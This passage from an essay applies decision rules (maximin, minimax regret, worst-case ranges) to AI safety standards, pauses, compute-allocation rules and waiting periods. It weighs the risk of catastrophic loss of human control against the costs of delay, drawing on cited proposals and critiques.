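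Restoring a safety standard doesn't undo the risk a company took while the standard was lower. Suppose a company temporarily raises the maximum chance of catastrophe it allows per system from 2 percent to 10 percent, and builds three systems before restoring the old limit. If each system carries the maximum allowed risk and the risks are independent, the total chance of catastrophe is about 27 percent, compared with 6 percent under the old limit.

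Other companies may also keep the lower bar after the first one restores its own, which was part of GovAI's worry about imitation. A mistake in lowering the bar is easier to contain if the looser bar applies only to systems the developer can still withdraw. Anthropic's August report already assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and a standard could set a different bar for each. Even then, the developer would have to notice the danger and withdraw the system before it did irreversible harm.

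## Is there a choice that holds up whichever premise fails?

Comparing choices by expected loss requires credences, and the evidence for them is poor. Expert estimates of the risk range from effectively zero to 99.9 percent, and the chance that rivals would hold back depends partly on what they expect each other to do. A decision-maker who doesn't trust any set of credences can still compare the choices' losses in each row of the loss table.

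### Avoiding the worst outcome

The precautionary principle in environmental policy calls for caution under this kind of doubt, or roughly "better safe than sorry". The version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't help in choosing between measures.

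The maximin rule is more definite, since it selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows how overcautious this can be. Suppose one option yields 7 with good luck and 6 with bad, while another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first even if bad luck is very unlikely, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

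The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to special conditions, which he takes from John Rawls. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (2004), he limits it to cases where the people deciding lack relevant probabilities or have good reason to doubt them, care little about the gains they might miss, and face unacceptable outcomes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later work adds that the threat must be realistic. Gardiner thinks climate change arguably qualifies, since stabilising emissions would cost "only" about 2 percent of world production while some of the possible damage is catastrophic. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that the principle matches people's intuitions, even in the standard environmental cases.

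Advanced AI meets some of these conditions. The probabilities are doubtful, extinction is unacceptable, and researchers have described plausible ways it could happen. It is less clear that people care little about the gains. Someone who expects AI only to make comfortable people wealthier might care little, but someone who expects it to bring 1,400 more years of life would not. Whether AI meets this condition therefore depends on the same disagreement about values that makes the safety standard uncertain.

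Even if every condition held, maximin would not settle this choice, because it needs an option with an acceptable worst outcome. In the climate case, that option is paying the 2 percent. Here, every choice could end in catastrophe. Holding leaves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe when restraint works and a 25 percent risk when a rival builds. Applied strictly, maximin would even favour building, which is not the cautious choice, because a catastrophe after a harmful delay is slightly worse than one without the delay.

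The rule still doesn't support holding when it is applied to the entries in the loss table, which already average over whether a catastrophe happens. The largest entry is 32 for holding, because a long delay might do great harm, and 20 for both building and reformulating.

A milder rule may suit people who distrust their credences but don't think them worthless. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for attending to bad cases. The first is that nobody can assign sharp probabilities, so people should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The second is that bad cases deserve extra weight even when their probabilities are clear. Someone who accepts the first reason can use a range of probabilities. Suppose the chance that no premise fails is between 30 and 70 percent, with the rest split evenly among the other three rows. At the most unfavourable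 point in that range, building loses 18.2, holding off 16.0 and reformulating 13.3.

### The smallest possible regret

Minimax regret is another rule that needs no probabilities. A choice's regret is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best choice in the same row, and a decision-maker using this rule picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

The two rules can disagree. In an example retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lake seems to be dying, and treating it with iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Scientists have three different opinions about what would happen. The lake's death counts as a loss of 12, and the harm to the animals counts as a loss of 5.

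| | Only treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lake | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Do nothing | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, since treating the lake could end in a loss of 17. Minimax regret favours treatment, because its maximum regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. The rules disagree because of the last column, in which the treatment fails. The losses in that column determine the choice under maximin, whereas minimax regret counts only the 5 wasted on treatment.

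The regrets in the running example are as follows.

| | Building | Holding | Reformulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No premise fails | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Risk estimate too high | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Bar too strict | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Restraint infeasible | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | **15** | **12** | **6** |

Changing the safety standard holds up best, by a wide margin. Whichever premise is wrong, it scores at most 6 points below the best choice. This comparison doesn't require estimating how likely each premise is to be wrong.

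The result still depends on the losses, though, and it is fragile. Reformulating remains the best choice only if the new standard brings the risk below 16 percent. At 18 percent, the largest regret from reformulating rises to 14 and holding becomes the best choice. The weight given to future people matters just as much. If all future generations together count half as much as the people alive today, a catastrophe is a loss of 150 instead of 100. The largest regrets are then 24 for building, 10 for reformulating and 8 for holding, so holding is again the best choice. Minimax regret can protect decision-makers from bad credences, but those who disagree about values may still reach different choices.

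Adding an option can also change how the rule ranks the existing ones. For example, a fourth option might lose 10 if the bar is too strict and 30 in every other row. Hardly anyone would choose it, but adding it raises the regret from holding in the third row from 12 to 22. Building then ranks above holding, even though the losses from both are unchanged. A committee using this rule should therefore agree on the list of serious options before it calculates anything.

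### Choosing an option that is never the best

Reformulating never has the lowest loss on its own. It ties with building in the last two rows of the table, and another choice beats it in each of the first two. A critic might conclude that reformulating can't be right, because anyone who knew the truth could do at least as well with another choice.

*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) discusses a case, originally from Donald Regan, that shows why this doesn't follow. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft.

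| Where the sandbags go | Deaths if the miners are in A | Deaths if they are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Shaft A | 0 | 10 |
| Shaft B | 10 | 0 |
| Neither shaft | 1 | 1 |

The rescuers should block neither shaft. At even odds, blocking one shaft kills five miners on average, while blocking neither kills one. Yet the rescuers know that blocking neither isn't the best option, since blocking the right shaft would save everybody.

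The rescuers ought to block neither shaft, but a simple argument seems to show that they ought to block one. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block A. If the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other. Many philosophers respond that "ought" has two senses, one relative to all the facts and one relative to what people know. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that on this view, an adviser who knew where the miners were and said "No, you ought to block A" would not really be disagreeing with the rescuers. Their own, more radical solution is to deny that "you ought to do Q" always follows from P and "if P, you ought to do Q".

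If the risk estimate is too high, the builder ought to build, and if no premise fails, the builder ought to hold off. When these are the only two possibilities, changing the safety standard has the lowest expected loss if the credence that the estimate is too high is between 75 and 90 percent. Whichever solution is right, people can make the same mistake about AI by inferring that the right choice must be either building or holding off, and dismissing a new standard as a compromise that is wrong in both cases.

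The right choice in such cases depends on the size of the possible losses, so acting on the most probable answer can be a mistake. Kolodny and MacFarlane mention a driver at a blind junction on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, in which case it would be best to drive straight through at speed, but the driver should still slow down in case there is one. If the only danger were a muddy puddle, the same odds would justify driving through at speed.

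Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, describes a doctor choosing among three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. One drug would relieve the complaint without curing it. Of the other two, one would cure the patient completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The doctor should prescribe the first drug, even though the doctor knows one of the others would be better.

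These cases make middle courses look more attractive than they sometimes are, because the middle option in them has an almost certain and fairly good result. Reformulating the safety standard, by contrast, leaves a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if no premise fails. If the doctor's safer drug killed one patient in ten, it would still be better than a blind choice between the other two, but a sensible doctor would not treat the skin condition at all.

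### Building the brakes

Some proposals avoid choosing between building and holding off by preparing to hold off later. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", or giving humanity the option to restrain AI if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He thinks the case for having this option is quite strong, though he is unsure when to use it.

The running example gives a rough idea of how much brakes help. Let q again be the chance that everyone can hold. Suppose a builder can find out whether restraint works before committing itself. It then holds and loses 5 if restraint works, and builds and loses 20 if not. Its expected loss is 20 − 15q, so every ten percentage points that preparation adds to q reduce that loss by 1.5. If the builder has to commit first, preparation helps only if it raises q above the 25 percent threshold for holding. Raising q from 10 to 20 percent would then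 change nothing, while raising it from 10 to 50 percent would reduce the expected loss by 5.

Preparation also does fairly well in the other rows. If the risk estimate is too high or the bar too strict, nobody has to use the brakes, and only the effort of building them is wasted. Less is wasted if they have other uses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument in environmental policy for "dual purpose" measures, which bring local benefits even if they fail at their main aim. Tests and monitoring that also catch ordinary misuse of AI would qualify.

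The July petition from AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks for brakes in this sense. It warns that progress could speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society "may need the option to buy time". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but it doesn't ask anyone to pause or even slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes tools for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary".

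That modesty helps explain the range of people who signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The wording leaves room for signers to hold different views. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, hopes the statement will make it widely understood that coordination may be needed, and wants companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that people must coordinate to slow down a "deadly race" in order to survive.

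By September, some of the signatories wanted more than preparation. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on one Saturday. The headline overstates what happened, since companies can endorse a slower pace without agreeing on how slow it should be.

Companies keep building while governments prepare the brakes. If no premise fails and the dangerous system arrives before the brakes are ready, the preparation will have been worth nothing. Brakes also need a rule for when to release them. Carlsmith warns against picturing a single pause in which researchers solve the problem permanently. He prefers limits that apply at each new level of capability, with standards that developers can meet and that account for the effects of further delay. He criticises advocates who would demand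 something like a formal proof of safety, or who favour restraint at a 1 percent risk without asking how fast the risk is falling.

### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines a more ambitious middle course, in which a regulator promises to limit both danger and delay. Its model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats the best human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control.

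The ceiling limits the risk of catastrophe to about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The deadline allows no stage of development to come more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake. Meeting either limit depends on the productivity of safety research, *a*, which nobody has measured. Gan's scenario assumes *a* = 1, which means that a month of research at a company's usual effort removes 8.3 percent of all later danger.

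The final system needs at least 17.2 months of all-out safety research if a is 1, and 17.2 / a months in general. With 30 months available, both promises are impossible unless

17.2 / a ≤ 30

which means that a has to be at least 0.57. No clever ordering of the work gets round this, because the knowledge has to exist before the final system does. The condition is also generous, since it leaves no computing power for developing the system.

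Gan then describes a plan that works if a is at least 0.69. For the first year, the company stops development and stops serving customers, and puts all its computing power into safety research. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the company can then follow its original development schedule, exactly 12 months late, with an eighth of its computers instead of half. The other seven eighths keep working on safety. At a = 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and at a = 1 it is 2 percent. For values of a between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither gives a plan that works nor shows that none exists.

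Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and they would get nothing until month 30. A company would probably not accept this plan unless the law imposed it on competitors as well. Better knowledge of the research would make the loss much smaller. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below a = 1, seven and a half months of pure safety research would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 percent. That shorter plan has no margin, so it would still leave an 8 percent risk if a is exactly 1.

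The ceiling alone gives less protection than it seems to. Three companies that each took the maximum risk it allows for 30 months would together have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The plan does much better because its monthly risk stays far below the ceiling until near the end. A limit on total risk would directly guard against monthly risks adding up this way.

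Most of the numbers are judgements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent, the number of companies and the year of available delay. It also guessed that government-enforced safety reviews would lower the risk to about 40 percent. Gan worked backwards from that guess to get the productivity of safety research, treating the reviews as equivalent to a 12-month pause. The figures for the growth of computing power and its division between uses are illustrative. So 0.57 is a fraction of an uncertain number, and no regulator could look it up. Replacing the 75 percent with 25, 10 or 5 leaves the 0.57 unchanged, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. The inequality is sounder than the numbers in it, because any strict limit on danger, combined with any limit on delay, requires safety research to be productive enough.

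### Which rules survive weak safety research?

If the research turns out to be weak, staying under a risk ceiling means holding off for a long time. A company that does so finishes 25 months late if the research is half as productive as assumed and 52 months late if it is a quarter as productive, and either delay would use up the lead.

A regulator could instead fix how companies use their computers. The dates would then be known in advance, but the risk would be uncertain. Gan tested such rules, and the ceiling, against ten versions of how safety research might work. Gan adjusted each rule to use a year's delay and set the risk at full speed to 75 percent in every version. The table shows the change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points.

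| Rule | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ceiling | 74 lower | 24 higher |
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 71 lower | 15 lower |
| Pause, with the freed computing power going to safety | 68 lower | 21 lower |
| Only older AI models may do AI research | 36 lower | 12 higher |

Of the four options, the ceiling has both the best result and the worst. The two rules that move computing power into safety research early reduce the risk in all ten versions, which is the robustness someone needs when they can't trust their credences. The pause has the least bad worst result. However, all ten versions share the model's other assumptions, including that rivals stay behind and that everybody obeys.

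A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), applies minimax regret to this problem. A regulator must divide computing power among developing stronger models, safety research and serving customers before anyone knows how safety research works. For each way it might work, regret is how much worse the chosen division does than the one an informed regulator would have picked. In the cases tested, committing early leads to little regret unless safety work also makes systems more capable. Such work changes what each division costs, and therefore which divisions the regulator can afford.

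The same paper considers taking the extra computing power from customers, mostly in the early months, and leaving capability research alone. If customers give up about two months' worth of services, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent for someone who starts from a lower estimate. Cutting capability research as well would improve the result by less than one percentage point. But by one leading company's accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power goes to uses other than serving paying customers. In that situation, customers lose less if the computing power comes from capability research.

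This gives some support to the loss table's figures for reformulating. An equally strong effect on a 20 percent risk would leave about 11 percent, close to the table's 10 percent. Because stronger models arrive on time, the reduction doesn't depend on rivals holding back. If restraint is infeasible, a builder who does this loses about 11, whereas the table assumed no gain in safety and a loss of 20. A standard of this type would require effort, measured in computing power, and would let development continue whatever the remaining risk. For someone who starts with a risk estimate of 75 percent, it would permit a system more likely than not to end in catastrophe.

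### Waiting periods

Amodei would instead make companies wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if a government agency decided to extend the wait, before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with no human involved. He considers using AI to write data filters harmless, and a waiting period sets a limit somewhere between the two.

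Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up throughout. These figures are medians of very wide distributions. By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run, during which most of its other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

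Lifland welcomes waiting periods but would make them longer. At the rate of safety progress in Gan's scenario, four weeks removes about 8 percent of the later danger, and three and a half to five months removes 26 to 35 percent. In the running example, the 14-day wait would lower a 20 percent risk to about 18.5 percent, and the longer wait to between 13 and 15 percent. The delay would do very little harm, since at actual death rates a loss of 3 corresponds to about four years of delay.

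That calculation is probably too favourable. A waiting period resembles the last rule in the table, under which only older models may do AI research. That rule's best result was the weakest of the four, and in its worst version it raised the risk. It slows progress most near the end, when AI is improving fastest, so the extra months come when the systems are already dangerous. A rule that moved computing power into safety at the start would use the same delay better.

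### Häggström's objection

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks no such slowdown is enough. He had earlier compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is, who needs to stop rather than slow to 50. After reading the November essay, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer description of Amodei's offer than slowing to 50.

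To support this, Häggström calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the point of no return, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. He writes that three more months of life would normally be a wonderful gift, but that Amodei has other options, including giving up the project. Häggström is deliberately generous to Amodei in assuming that no progress happens during the waits. Lifland estimates that the same policy would add about a third as much time.

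His best point is the comparison with other options. A small delay only cuts the risk from 20 percent to 18.5, while holding lowers it to 2 percent if no premise fails. A company that offers a small delay would like people to compare it with full speed instead, because that makes the delay look good.

The fog analogy is less convincing. Driving slowly doesn't move the edge, but it gives the driver more time to look for it. The driver should stop if the fog is so thick that looking never helps, but slowing down may be enough if instruments can find the edge given a few more minutes. Häggström and Amodei therefore disagree about how much safety researchers can learn in the time available, which nobody has measured.

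Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer waits until its competitors do. He holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, unconditionally. That is hard to dispute for someone with no rivals, but if a more dangerous rival takes over when a company stops, stopping may not delay anything. In the example, stopping raises the risk from 20 to 25 percent. The principle supports a unilateral stop only if there is reason to think that rivals would slow down too or are no more dangerous.

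### When is a middle course worse than either extreme?

A middle course helps most when building and holding are equally good. If only the risk estimate is in doubt, building and holding each lose 5 at 83 percent credence that the estimate is too high. Reformulating the safety standard loses 4.3 there, which makes it the best of the three. A new standard that lowers the risk only to 18 percent loses 5.7 there and is not the best option at any credence. It is worse than both building and holding at credences between 50 and 87.5 percent.

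Slowing down can also make things worse if people learn nothing in the extra time, because they are exposed to each dangerous system for longer. In Gan's scenario, when safety research produces nothing, reserving fixed minimum shares for customers and safety raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points compared with full speed, and restricting AI research to older models raises it by 16.8 points.

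Medium-length pauses have a similar problem. Gan shows that if a company pauses once and then resumes the same development path, the safest pause is either none at all or the longest the deadline allows. Each month of research leaves less danger to remove, which reduces the benefit of another month of research and the risk of waiting by the same proportion. So if the first month of the pause is worth taking, the last month before the deadline is too.

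That result concerns only the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's model also includes deaths among people waiting for advanced AI, and the number who die each month doesn't fall as safety research advances. In that model, another month of delay eventually leads to more deaths than it prevents, so a pause of medium length can still be best.
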